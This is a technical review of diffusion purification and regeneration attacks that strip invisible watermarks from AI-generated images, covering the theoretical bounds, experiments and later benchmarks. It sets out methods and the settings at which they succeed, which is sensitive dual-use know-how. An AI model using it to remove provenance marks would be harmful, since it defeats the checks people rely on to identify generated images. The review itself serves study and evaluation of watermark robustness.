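# The diffusion purification attack of Saberi and co-authors on invisible image watermarks

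## How the attack works and what its mathematical bound guarantees

An invisible image watermark is a signal in a picture that a matching detector can read but a viewer does not notice. In diffusion purification, an attacker tries to remove the watermark by adding random noise to the picture and then taking the noise out with a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to turn noise into images step by step. The result looks much like the watermarked picture, but the detector often no longer finds the watermark.

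In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues present a theorem about this attack that limits every possible watermark detector and, separately, experiments in which existing detectors failed. The paper came out of the University of Maryland in September 2023 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had proposed much the same idea in June 2023, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. They described a wider family of "regeneration attacks", which rebuild an image with a generative model so that the watermark disappears. These attacks matter in practice because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have pledged to watermark the images their systems produce.

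The theorem guarantees very little at the noise level of the main experiment, so it needs to be considered separately from the experimental results.

### Keys, scores and errors

A watermarking scheme has an embedder and a detector. The embedder changes the image slightly, in a way that depends on a secret key, usually a string of bits (64 in most of the Maryland experiments). The detector takes an image and a key and returns a score, and a higher score means the image is more likely to carry that key's mark. Post-hoc schemes add the mark to a finished image, while in-generation schemes add it as part of the process that creates the image.

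The simplest kind of score is a count of matching bits. The detector extracts a string of bits from the image and compares it with the key. The bits from an unmarked image are effectively random, so about half match by chance. For a 32-bit key, Zhao and colleagues required at least 23 matches to count an image as watermarked, which roughly one unmarked image in a hundred reaches by chance.

Any such threshold allows two kinds of error. The evasion error is the share of watermarked images that the detector misses, and the spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers the spoofing error and raises the evasion error. The sum of the two measures how well a detector performs. A perfect detector has a sum of 0, while one that flips a coin, flags everything, or flags nothing has a sum of 1.

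Researchers also want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because a respectable value may come entirely from thresholds that produce too many false positives. Even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false accusations when checking a million ordinary photographs. A stricter measure is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of watermarked images that the detector catches when it may wrongly flag only one unmarked image in a thousand.

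The last quantity is the perturbation budget, meaning how far watermarking moves an image from its unmarked version. It is usually measured as L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' values. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a change far too faint to see at any one pixel can add up to a sizeable distance.

### A defence turned into an attack

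Diffusion purification began as a defense against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed cleaning such images before classification by adding a little noise and then denoising them. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) credits them as the first to use a diffusion model this way and notes that Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time.

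Nie and colleagues' reasoning about adversarial perturbations applies almost unchanged to watermarks. An adversarial perturbation is a small local structure added to a natural image, and noise smooths away small local structures first. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily closer as the noise increases. They also recognized that too much noise destroys the picture's content along with the perturbation, so the best amount is intermediate, and for most adversarial perturbations it is small. A watermark is also a faint, structured change to an image, but the person who added it wants it to survive.

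The procedure has two steps. Call the image x₀. The attacker first draws a noisy image x_t at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution:

x_t ~ N( √ᾱ_t · x₀ , (1 − ᾱ_t) · I )

The attacker shrinks every pixel value by the factor √ᾱ_t and adds independent noise with variance 1 − ᾱ_t. The noise level t is the fraction of the diffusion model's noising steps that the attacker applies. As t rises from 0 to 1, ᾱ_t falls from 1 (the untouched image) to 0 (only noise). Both the preprint and the conference version mistakenly describe ᾱ_t as an "increasing" function of t, although in the same sentence it goes from 1 to 0.

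Then the diffusion model removes the noise. A model with N steps runs the last N × t of them, and at each step it replaces some of the noise with detail that is plausible for a natural picture. Nothing in this process directs the model to restore the watermark's faint pattern. Saberi and colleagues used the existing ImageNet model from the earlier work on defence.

Saberi and colleagues call this a "no-box" attack because the attacker does not need the key, the embedder, the detector or even the name of the watermarking scheme. Someone without the key cannot write its pattern into an unmarked image, so purification mostly lowers the scores of watermarked images and does not consistently raise those of unmarked ones. In practice, the detector therefore misses more watermarked images.

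### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns two populations of images, the unmarked ones, R, and the ones that carry a mark made with a particular key, F. Suppose the attacker purifies both at noise level t. Then for every detector, whatever its design,

evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ_t · W / (2√2 · √(1 − ᾱ_t)) )

Here erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When the argument is small, the right-hand side is close to 1 and no detector can do much better than guessing. As the argument grows, the right-hand side falls towards 0, where the theorem rules out almost no detectors.

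W is the Wasserstein distance between the unmarked and watermarked images. It is the smallest average L2 distance over all ways of pairing images from one population with images from the other. One such pairing matches each image with its own watermarked copy, so the average distance between them is an upper limit on W. Saberi and colleagues measured this average and used it in place of W because W itself takes a lot of computation.

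The proof pairs unmarked images with watermarked ones so that the average distance between partners, W, is as small as possible. The first step of the attack adds noise, which turns each image in a pair into a distribution of possible noisy images. The centres of the two distributions are √ᾱ_t times as far apart as the original images were, and each distribution has a standard deviation of √(1 − ᾱ_t). The ratio of that separation to that standard deviation determines how much the distributions overlap, and it is the ratio inside the error function. The proof then averages over all the pairs to extend the result to whole populations of images. Because the error function flattens out as it rises, the average of its values across the pairs cannot exceed its value at the average distance, W.

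The overlap between the distributions of watermarked and unwatermarked images then limits how well any detector can tell them apart. The separation between two distributions is measured by their total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. The images a detector flags are one such set, so its hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation. Equivalently, its miss rate and false alarm rate must add up to at least one minus the total variation.

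Denoising cannot restore a distinction that the noise has erased, because the denoiser works from the noisy image alone. If a detector could tell purified watermarked images from purified unmarked ones, anyone with the noisy images could tell those apart equally well by running the denoiser and then the detector, and the previous step limits how well that can be done. This holds for any denoiser, even a poor one or one that isn't a diffusion model. A better denoiser helps the attacker indirectly, since it leaves a presentable image after heavier noise, and heavier noise raises the lower bound on the detector's error.

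### What the bound comes to in numbers

The proof appears sound, but whether its guarantee is useful depends on the size of W relative to the noise. The paper gives no worked value for any scheme, so the figures that follow are new calculations from its published numbers.

Saberi and colleagues plotted their bound for a diffusion model whose noise per step rises evenly from 0.0008 to 0.0120. If the model has 1,000 steps, a common choice, ᾱ_t is about 0.68 at t = 0.2, the setting of their main experiment. Among the schemes they measured, the neural watermark RivaGAN has the smallest perturbation budget, an average distance of 4.19. Substituting 4.19 for W makes the argument of the error function about 2.17, so the two errors must sum to at least 0.002. At t = 0.3, the minimum sum is 0.046.

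| Distance in place of W | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 4.19 (RivaGAN, as published) | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.35 |
| 8.38 (RivaGAN, doubled) | 0.000000001 | 0.00007 | 0.06 |

An error floor of 0.002 still allows a detector that is almost always right, even though the noise is much stronger than the watermark at any single pixel value. At t = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.56 at each value, some seventy times the typical change that RivaGAN makes there. But the watermark covers nearly 200,000 values, and a detector looking for exactly the right pattern could add up the evidence from all of them. Because the noise is independent from value to value, it would largely cancel in the sum, leaving the watermark about six standard deviations above the noise.

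The last row of the table addresses a question about units. The distances were published without a pixel scale. Diffusion models of this type normally work on values from −1 to 1, so if the distances refer to values from 0 to 1, they need doubling before they go into the formula. They do seem to refer to values from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues report the image quality of two of the same schemes as PSNR, a measure of closeness in decibels, with about 40.6 for RivaGAN and 28.5 for StegaStamp, a scheme with a heavier mark. The Maryland distances of 4.19 and 17.40 convert to 40.5 and 28.1 decibels on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other usual scale gives close values. Doubling the distance reduces the guarantee for RivaGAN at t = 0.2 to about one in a billion.

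Saberi and colleagues instead concluded from their plot that the guaranteed error is "considerable, for real-world values of Wasserstein distance". According to the table, this holds for distances of 1 or 2, and to a degree for RivaGAN's published distance at t = 0.5, but they warn that the attack may already alter images too much at t = 0.3. It does not hold at t = 0.2 for any of the average distances they list, the smallest of which is RivaGAN's.

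The claim could still hold if the true W is far enough below the average distance. For example, if a watermark slightly brightened half of all images and darkened the other half, every image would change, but the population as a whole might look almost the same, and W would be close to zero. Real watermarks are not like this, or no detector could read them, but some of their changes may cancel in a similar way. If the true W for RivaGAN were 1 in the model's units, the floor at t = 0.2 would be 0.46, and "considerable" would be fair. The published measurements are not enough to determine how far W lies below the average.

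The theorem also has a version for latent space, the compressed representation in which many image generators work. The formula is the same, except that W is now the distance between the two populations of compressed images. This version does not obviously strengthen the guarantee, because in the latent space that Saberi and colleagues measured, RivaGAN's average distance is 8.47 and the smallest for any scheme is 5.47.

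The bound applies to every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built, but at the usual setting it guarantees very little error. The experiments found AUROC below 0.65 for some schemes, but only with the detectors that came with those schemes. The theorem alone would force AUROC down to 0.65 only if the lower bound on the error sum were about 0.84, so these detectors did much worse than the theorem requires. One plausible reason is that nobody had trained them on purified images. The theorem leaves open whether a detector trained on such images could find what is left of the watermark, and some later designers have trained their schemes against regeneration. A trace can be statistically present even if no detector that people know how to train can find it.

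### The guarantee of Zhao and colleagues

The theorem in the other paper is a close relative. Zhao and colleagues call a watermark Δ-invisible if it moves an image by a distance of at most Δ. Their attacker converts the image to some other representation (or leaves it as it is), adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ there, and reconstructs. A number L records how much the conversion stretches or compresses the watermark, with L = 1 when there is no conversion. For any detector with a spoofing error of ε₁, the evasion error is then at least

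Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Telling the two kinds of purified image apart is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number came from, when their centres are LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. The proof borrows its tools from differential privacy, the theory of how much noise hides one person's record in a database.

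With L = 1 and the noise in matching units, the smallest error sum this formula permits is the Maryland lower bound with Δ in place of W. Zhao and colleagues compare one image with its own watermarked copy, so their limit applies even to a detector that has the original. The Maryland theorem compares whole populations of images, so its bound can be stronger if W is smaller than the typical distance between an image and its watermarked copy.

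Their version also gives the entire trade-off between the two errors, so it directly bounds TPR at a low FPR. For images that the watermark moves by 4.19, on the schedule used above and without the doubling, the formula allows a detector to catch up to 99.9% at 0.1% FPR when t = 0.2, and up to 82% when t = 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues write that after the attack "no detection algorithm could work", which is true when the noise is large relative to the watermark. In the example they plot, σ is 1.16 times Δ, so TPR at 0.1% FPR can be at most about 1.3%. For RivaGAN at t = 0.2 in the pixel-space setting, the ratio is about 0.16. To raise it to 1.16, an attacker would need t of roughly 0.7, far more than enough to destroy the picture.

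Zhao and colleagues argue that working in latent space would ease the problem, because an encoder that has learned what natural images look like should preserve the picture and shrink the watermark. In their example, they treat L = 1 as an empirically valid upper limit. The Maryland distances suggest the opposite for RivaGAN, whose average distance roughly doubles in latent space, though they were measured with a different encoder and the units may not be comparable.

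Zhao and colleagues also guarantee the quality of the result, which the Maryland paper does not. If a denoiser can restore a noisy unmarked image to within some distance of the original, it can do the same for the watermarked copy, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. This guarantee too depends on the ratio of watermark to noise. In their simplified formula, the chance of failure is at most the square root of the chance for the unmarked image times a factor of exp(L²Δ²/σ²). That factor is about 2 in the example they plot, but about 10¹⁶ for RivaGAN at t = 0.2 in pixel space, where the simplified formula guarantees nothing.

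## What the 2023 experiments tested and found

Theorem 1 guarantees little at t = 0.2, so the evidence that purification works at that setting has to come from experiments. Saberi and colleagues compared 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, with watermarked counterparts from each scheme. They purified the images at t = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and measured how well each scheme's own detector could still distinguish the two groups. Their denoiser was an unconditional diffusion model for 256 by 256 pixel images, meaning that it works without a caption or label to guide it.

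The September 2023 preprint covered six schemes, gave its AUROCs as curves, and relied on sample pictures to show that the attack leaves images looking much the same. The February 2024 revision added a seventh scheme (MBRS), tables of AUROC and image quality, and a test of whether further processing restores the watermarks. The main finding did not change, but readers can use the added numbers to check how much the attack reduces image quality.

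### The seven schemes

The two oldest designs, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd, use fixed mathematical transforms. A wavelet transform separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail, and a cosine transform then describes each small block as a mixture of wave patterns. In the open-source library invisible-watermark 0.2.0, DwtDct writes each bit into the largest non-trivial coefficient of a block. DwtDctSvd also reduces the block to a few "singular values", which measure the strength of its main patterns, and writes the bit into those values.

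RivaGAN, WatermarkDM, MBRS and StegaStamp instead train one neural network to write the bits and another to read them. *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention* (2019) introduced RivaGAN for video, with an attention mechanism that selects which bits of the message each pixel carries. WatermarkDM was designed to mark a diffusion model's training images so that the model's outputs carry the mark too. Saberi and colleagues trained its two networks themselves, for 20 passes through ImageNet, and applied it to finished images.

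The changes made to an image between the writing and reading networks during training largely determine which kinds of damage the mark can withstand. *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021) aims for a mark that survives JPEG compression, but JPEG has a rounding step that blocks gradients, so the writing network cannot learn from the reading network's errors. The method therefore switches at random, from one small batch of images to the next, between real JPEG, a simulated version that lets gradients through, and no compression. StegaStamp's training simulates printing the picture and photographing the print, which damages the image more than JPEG does.

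Tree-Ring is the only one of the seven schemes that adds its mark during generation instead of to the finished picture. A diffusion model starts from an array of random noise. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, choose that array so that its Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves, contains a pattern of concentric rings. The model then generates an image as usual. To check an image, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then measures how far that noise is from the ring pattern. According to Wen and colleagues, the mark slightly changes the layout of the scene in ways a viewer cannot distinguish from ordinary random variation.

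### Low and high budgets

Saberi and colleagues divided the schemes into "low" and "high" perturbation budgets by average pixel distance, with the dividing line somewhere between WatermarkDM and StegaStamp. The third column below, calculated for this report, converts each distance into a typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. As before, this assumes that the published distances refer to values from 0 to 1.

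| Scheme | Pixel distance | Typical change, of 255 | Latent distance | AUROC at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 2.4 | 8.47 | 0.54–0.65 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 3.2 | 6.67 | 0.54–0.65 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 3.2 | 5.47 | 0.54–0.65 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 4.2 | 13.84 | 0.54–0.65 |
| MBRS | not given | – | not given | 0.54–0.65 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 10 | 118.17 | 0.966 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 68 | 52.81 | 0.976 |

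(The AUROC range is for the five low-budget schemes as a group.)

MBRS has no published distance because the revision did not add it to the September table of distances, but it seems to belong in the low group. Jia and colleagues report a PSNR above 36 decibels for their watermarked images, which at this image size corresponds to a distance of at most about 7, close to WatermarkDM's. The comparison is rough because MBRS's strength is adjustable and the Maryland experiments may have used a different setting.

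Tree-Ring's distance is hard to compare with the others because it more or less measures the difference between two different pictures. Its typical change of 68 levels out of 255 is what one would expect from such a comparison. Tree-Ring cannot mark an existing photograph, so Saberi and colleagues generated its images from captions that gave only the ImageNet class ("a photo of a" followed by the class name). They acknowledge that these images may not resemble their unmarked counterparts.

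For the same reason, 117.58 is a poor estimate of the Wasserstein distance W in Theorem 1. Replacing every picture in a collection with a different one of the same kind greatly changes each picture but barely changes the collection as a whole. Saberi and colleagues write that W becomes large for Tree-Ring, but 117.58 is only an upper limit on W, so it cannot establish that. Under the noise schedule they plotted, Tree-Ring's AUROC of 0.976 at t = 0.2 is consistent with the theorem for any W above about 1.7 in the model's units, so W could be far below 117.

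Of the two high-budget schemes, StegaStamp changes pixel values by only 10 levels, less than Tree-Ring does, but it moves the image's compressed representation in latent space more than twice as far. Zhao and colleagues tested four schemes, not including Tree-Ring, and found that StegaStamp moved images farthest from the original in both pixel and latent space.

### Detection after purification

At t = 0.2, the AUROC of all five low-budget detectors fell to not far above chance, while that of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring barely changed. The September version reports that, with a threshold loose enough to flag 5% of unmarked images, the low-budget detectors under attack caught fewer than 20% of watermarked ones, too few to police a photo-sharing site.

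The weaker setting, t = 0.1, did not defeat every low-budget scheme. WatermarkDM still had an AUROC of 0.876 and MBRS had 0.914. The stronger setting, t = 0.3, somewhat reduced detection of one high-budget scheme, StegaStamp, whose AUROC fell to 0.781. Saberi and colleagues attribute this partly to StegaStamp's pixel distance, which is far smaller than Tree-Ring's. They used a separate attack on the high-budget schemes, and also showed that an attacker can get unmarked images flagged as watermarked.

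A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 may still miss most watermarked images at a strict threshold. If the scores of marked and unmarked images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.914 corresponds to detecting only about 12% of watermarked images at a 0.1% false positive rate, and even Tree-Ring's 0.976 corresponds to about 38%. Real scores may not follow this pattern. If purification erased the watermark completely from a few images and left the rest untouched, the detector could have the same AUROC and still catch most watermarked images.

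The results are broadly consistent with a larger budget protecting a watermark, but they are weak evidence that budget is the cause, because the schemes also differ in where they put the mark and what their designers trained them to withstand. Tree-Ring may survive because its signal is in the broad layout of the scene, which a denoiser has to preserve to keep the picture recognizable. A cleaner test would vary the strength of a single scheme and hold everything else fixed. MBRS would suit this well because its designers included a multiplier that scales the mark without retraining.

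Experiments by Zhao and colleagues provide a check with different images and denoisers. They used 500 photographs from MS-COCO, another public collection, and 500 images generated by Stable Diffusion, an open model. Before any attack, the detectors found the mark in every photograph. With the detection threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, regeneration removed more than 99% of the marks left by DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and another scheme called SSL. StegaStamp was again the exception, and only a diffusion model with substantial noise removed its mark effectively.

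### Trying to recover the marks

If a trace of the watermark survives purification, small artefacts from the denoiser may be keeping the detector network from reading it, and cleaning up the image first might help. In the 2024 revision, Saberi and colleagues tried blurring the purified images, compressing them as JPEGs and purifying them a second time. None of these restored the low-budget watermarks.

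This rules out an easy repair, but the test is fairly mild. Each of the three treatments tends to erase faint detail, which would include whatever is left of the mark, and the second purification only repeats the attack. Retraining the detectors on purified images would have been a much more demanding test.

### How much the attack changes the picture

According to the abstract, purification removes low-budget watermarks "with minimal changes to images". In the revision's figures, purified images from most of the low-budget schemes had a PSNR of about 26 decibels and an SSIM of about 0.72 at t = 0.2, compared with the watermarked inputs. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and identical images score 1.

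Those are not small changes by the standards of watermarking. Zhao and colleagues measured the watermarks themselves, before any attack, on the same two scales:

| Change to the image | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a RivaGAN mark | 40.55 | 0.978 |
| Adding a DwtDctSvd mark | 39.38 | 0.983 |
| Adding a StegaStamp mark | 28.50 | 0.911 |
| Purifying at t = 0.2 (Maryland) | about 26 | about 0.72 |

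A PSNR of 26 corresponds to a pixel distance of about 22, roughly five times as far as RivaGAN's watermark moves the image. That is also a larger change than the one made by StegaStamp's watermark, which Zhao and colleagues describe as causing noticeable blurring. By the paper's own measure, removing a low-budget watermark therefore takes a high-budget change. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different images, but the gap is large.

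Still, both scores can exaggerate the change a viewer would see. If the denoiser redraws a lawn with every blade of grass in a slightly different place, the pixel values change a great deal, but the picture still shows the same lawn. The scores can also understate the change. Zhao and colleagues also tried attacks with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. These attacks scored higher on PSNR and SSIM than diffusion did but left the pictures blurrier. At t = 0.2, "minimal" seems a fair description of how much the scene changes at a glance. It would be wrong for a photograph whose fine detail matters, such as a face in a crowd or small print on a sign, because the detail the denoiser adds need not match the original.

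This trade-off limits the attacker most with StegaStamp, whose AUROC drops only at t = 0.3, when the picture may already be too damaged. At t = 0.1 the pictures change less, but WatermarkDM and MBRS keep much of their signal. The September version suggested that an attacker could undermine watermarks even below t = 0.2, with minimal loss of quality. The later AUROCs make that less certain for WatermarkDM and MBRS, unless their detection at low false positive rates was much worse than the AUROCs suggest.

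Other regeneration attacks may degrade images less. Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of RivaGAN's marks while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels, measured against the original unmarked images. So an attacker can probably remove marks with less damage than a PSNR of 26 decibels indicates.

### Purification in latent space

Saberi and colleagues also ran a version of the attack in latent space, using Stable Diffusion instead of the ImageNet model. Since Stable Diffusion takes text as guidance, they captioned each watermarked image with a model called BLIP and gave the caption to the denoiser. The caption helps the denoiser restore the right subject when noise has hidden it.

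This version has a different drawback. Each latent value influences a whole patch of pixels, so adding heavy noise to the latent values can change objects and shapes as well as texture. At t = 0.5, the attack drastically changed most of the sample images, but not those with Tree-Ring watermarks, perhaps because they came from a diffusion model similar to the one used in the attack, which could easily generate something close to them again.

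The noise level t means something slightly different in the two versions. The latent distances in the table are only a rough guide to which schemes should survive, because they come from an image compressor called VQGAN rather than Stable Diffusion's own compressor. Zhao and colleagues' diffusion attack also used Stable Diffusion, and its high removal rates for DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN show that working in latent space can defeat such marks without the drastic changes seen at t = 0.5.

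### The limits of the design

A hundred images are enough to show that detection has fallen sharply, but not to rank the schemes. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of around 0.6 from 100 images of each kind has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The low-budget results of 0.54 to 0.65 are therefore weak evidence of which of the five schemes is most robust, and the gap of 0.01 between StegaStamp and Tree-Ring at t = 0.2 is too small to be meaningful. The drop from near-perfect detection to 0.65 or less is far too large to be due to chance.

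The small sample is a more serious problem at the low false positive rates a real detector would need. If a threshold flags none of 100 unmarked images, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, thirty times the 0.1% standard. For schemes that count matching bits, the rate can be calculated without a large sample, since random bits will produce 45 or more matches out of 64 in fewer than one in a thousand images. Saberi and colleagues instead varied the threshold and reported AUROC.

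The choice of images probably helped the attacker somewhat. The denoiser was trained on ImageNet, which was also the source of the test photographs, so it was filling in detail for the kind of picture it was trained on. The test images were also small. On a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same faint change to every pixel would add up to four times the distance, which gives a detector more evidence to combine. The results of Zhao and colleagues on MS-COCO make it unlikely that the attack depends on a match between the denoiser's training images and the test photographs, but they do not show how well it works against watermarks designed for large images.

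All seven schemes came from published research, and the experiments did not include the proprietary watermarks that companies such as Google have built for their own generators. But two of the schemes, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd, have a link to a watermark used in practice. Saberi and colleagues cite a 2007 textbook on digital watermarking as the source for both, and Wen and colleagues trace the watermark that Stable Diffusion used in 2023 to the same book.

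## What independent benchmarks found

Each of the 2023 studies chose its own images, attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark uses the same ones to test every scheme. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) was the first standard benchmark for this generation of watermarks. It has 26 attacks, eight measures of image quality and three sets of 5,000 images: photographs from MS-COCO, images generated by Stable Diffusion, and images generated by DALL·E 3.

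Some of the attacks are ordinary distortions such as rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Others are adversarial, meaning they make small, calculated changes to mislead the detector. The rest are regeneration attacks, credited in the benchmark to Saberi and colleagues and to Zhao and colleagues.

*WAVES* is not fully independent of the earlier work. Most of its authors were at the University of Maryland, like Saberi's team, and two had helped design Tree-Ring. Their involvement does not seem to have helped Tree-Ring, which did much worse in the benchmark than in the 2023 experiments.

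An and colleagues left the low-budget schemes out of their main comparison. They took the 2023 results as sufficient evidence against DwtDct, DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and WatermarkDM, and concentrated on StegaStamp, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, which had looked stronger. In an appendix, they also tested DwtDct and MBRS and found both vulnerable to regeneration, which confirms the 2023 finding for two of the five low-budget schemes.

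*WAVES* includes a table of earlier studies that lists Saberi and colleagues as using no image quality metrics, although the ICLR version of their paper reports PSNR and SSIM. This is probably because *WAVES* cites the preprint and first appeared in January 2024, a month before the revision that added both metrics.

### AUROC or detection at a low false positive rate

Saberi and colleagues reported AUROC. An and colleagues instead measured the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, because AUROC can hide poor detection at low false positive rates.

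For the low-budget schemes, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the stricter one only makes the 2023 result look worse for them. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to catching about 0.5% of watermarked images at 0.1% FPR.

The choice of metric matters a great deal for schemes that seem to survive the attack. On the same assumption, a detector that catches 61% of watermarked images at 0.1% FPR has an AUROC of about 0.99, and one that catches 94% has an AUROC of about 0.9995. Although the AUROCs are nearly equal, the first detector misses more than six times as many watermarked images at that FPR.

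AUROC has the advantage of needing far fewer images than measuring detection at a low false positive rate. Even with 5,000 unmarked images, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the five or so that happen to score highest.

### Three schemes under regeneration

*WAVES* ran its diffusion attacks with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images from the newer version 2.1, to imitate an attacker whose model is worse than the provider's. The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR for each attack, averaged over all tested strengths. The strengths for a single diffusion pass ranged from about t = 0.04 to t = 0.2, assuming the usual 1,000 steps.

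| Attack | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diffusion pass | 0.001 | 0.612 | 0.943 |
| Two passes | 0.001 | 0.510 | 0.941 |
| Four passes | 0.000 | 0.443 | 0.909 |
| Encoding and decoding, no added noise | 0.217 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.000 | 0.563 | 0.414 |
| Rotation | 0.594 | 0.375 | 0.357 |

Detection rates varied somewhat with attack strength, which the averages don't show. After a single pass, StegaStamp's detection rate stayed above 0.7 at every noise level, while Tree-Ring's was below 0.95 even at the lowest. An and colleagues say this contradicts Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that Tree-Ring withstands regeneration.

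Repeating the attack made Tree-Ring watermarks harder to detect but also degraded the images more. The benchmark combines its eight quality measures into one score, on which 0.1 marks the least degraded tenth of all attacked images and 0.9 the most degraded tenth. The average score for Tree-Ring images rose from 0.32 after one pass to 0.47 after four.

Stable Signature failed completely, largely because of how it adds its watermark. Stable Diffusion and similar models create an image in latent space, and a decoder network then converts it to pixels. Stable Signature retrains that decoder so that every image it produces carries the watermark. A regeneration attack encodes the finished image and rebuilds it with a different decoder, which does not add the watermark.

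*WAVES* gives that explanation, but it seems incomplete. The attacker's decoder does not add a StegaStamp mark either, yet StegaStamp survives. Stable Signature's mark must also be too faint to pass through the encoder. Two other results in the table support this. Encoding and decoding without added noise removed most Stable Signature marks, and ordinary blur removed nearly all of them.

StegaStamp did worse against rotation and blur than against diffusion, so resistance to regeneration alone doesn't make a watermark robust. Rotation and blur are less of a threat in practice than the figures suggest, because a viewer can see that a picture is tilted or blurred, and a detector could try several rotations.

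### Pixel distance or latent distance

Under the pixel-space purification of 2023, Tree-Ring held up better than StegaStamp at the strongest setting. In *WAVES*, StegaStamp is clearly ahead.

The experiments differ in where the attacker adds the noise. The main attack of Saberi and colleagues added it to the pixels. The appendix to *WAVES* describes its regeneration attacks as converting the image to a latent representation and restoring it from there, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds and removes noise in latent space.

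The 2023 distances fit this difference. Tree-Ring moves an image farther than StegaStamp does in pixel space, but less far in latent space. In both experiments, the scheme with the larger distance in the space where the attacker added noise survived better. This is consistent with Theorem 1 and its latent version.

This is weak evidence at best, because with only two schemes the orders would match by chance half the time. The 2023 distances are also only a rough guide, especially for Tree-Ring, and the two experiments used different images and measures of detection.

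Tree-Ring's detection method may explain the result equally well. The detector finds the rings by working backwards from the picture's latent values, so any disturbance of those values interferes with detection. An and colleagues found this backward step inaccurate even on unattacked images. StegaStamp's detector reads the mark directly from the picture, and its designers trained it on heavily distorted images. Separating these explanations would require testing many more schemes, with distances measured in the attacker's own latent space.

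### A public contest to remove watermarks

In 2024, several of the people behind *WAVES*, together with Saberi, Zhao and others, organized a competition called "Erasing the Invisible" at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) describe its design and their winning entry in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*. The competition had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking methods the organizers had used but not the settings, while those in the "black-box" track knew neither.

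The organizers scored each entry on the share of images that the detectors still caught at a 0.1% false positive rate and on a combination of eight measures of image quality. In the black-box track, the winners removed 95.7% of the watermarks, which left about 13 of the 300 images detectable. The teams in second and third place removed 93.7% and 91.3%. In the other track, where teams knew the watermarking method, the winners removed 96.3%. Knowing the method does not seem to have helped them much, though the two tracks used different images.

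Shamshad and colleagues call the effect on image quality negligible. However, they used a stronger attack on images in which they could find no trace of a watermark, and those images lost some fine detail.

The winning black-box entry combined diffusion-based purification with other methods, chosen according to the kind of watermark the team suspected in each image, so the 95.7% result can't be attributed to purification alone. Entrants could also submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day and see their scores. The attacker in the 2023 experiments had no such feedback, and someone trying to get a watermarked picture past a private detector might not either. The contest is good evidence of what a skilled team can do with a few hundred images and repeated attempts, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary user can do in a single attempt.

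### WARP and newer image generators

By 2026, both the watermarks and the generators available to attackers had changed. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 schemes, 26 post-hoc and six in-generation, against 34 attacks. Its main results use 1,000 images from each of two collections. The benchmark does not cover proprietary watermarks such as Google's SynthID-Image.

Abud and colleagues set the false positive rate at 0.01%, ten times stricter than in *WAVES*. For schemes that hide a string of bits, they calculated the threshold instead of measuring it, assuming that each bit read from an unmarked image is a fair coin toss. They checked the assumption for one scheme with 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not perfectly random, but the calculated and measured detection rates differed only slightly.

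A scheme can look usable or unusable depending on how strict the detection threshold is. Averaged over all the attacks, HiDDeN, a 30-bit scheme from 2018, detected 82% of watermarked images when the threshold allowed one in ten unmarked images to be falsely flagged, but 1% when it allowed one in 100 million.

In the benchmark, DiffPure, the diffusion purification method of Nie and colleagues that Saberi and colleagues turned into an attack, was relatively weak. But regeneration with FLUX, a newer image generator released in 2024, was among the most destructive attacks, bringing the detection rate close to zero for the vast majority of post-hoc schemes.

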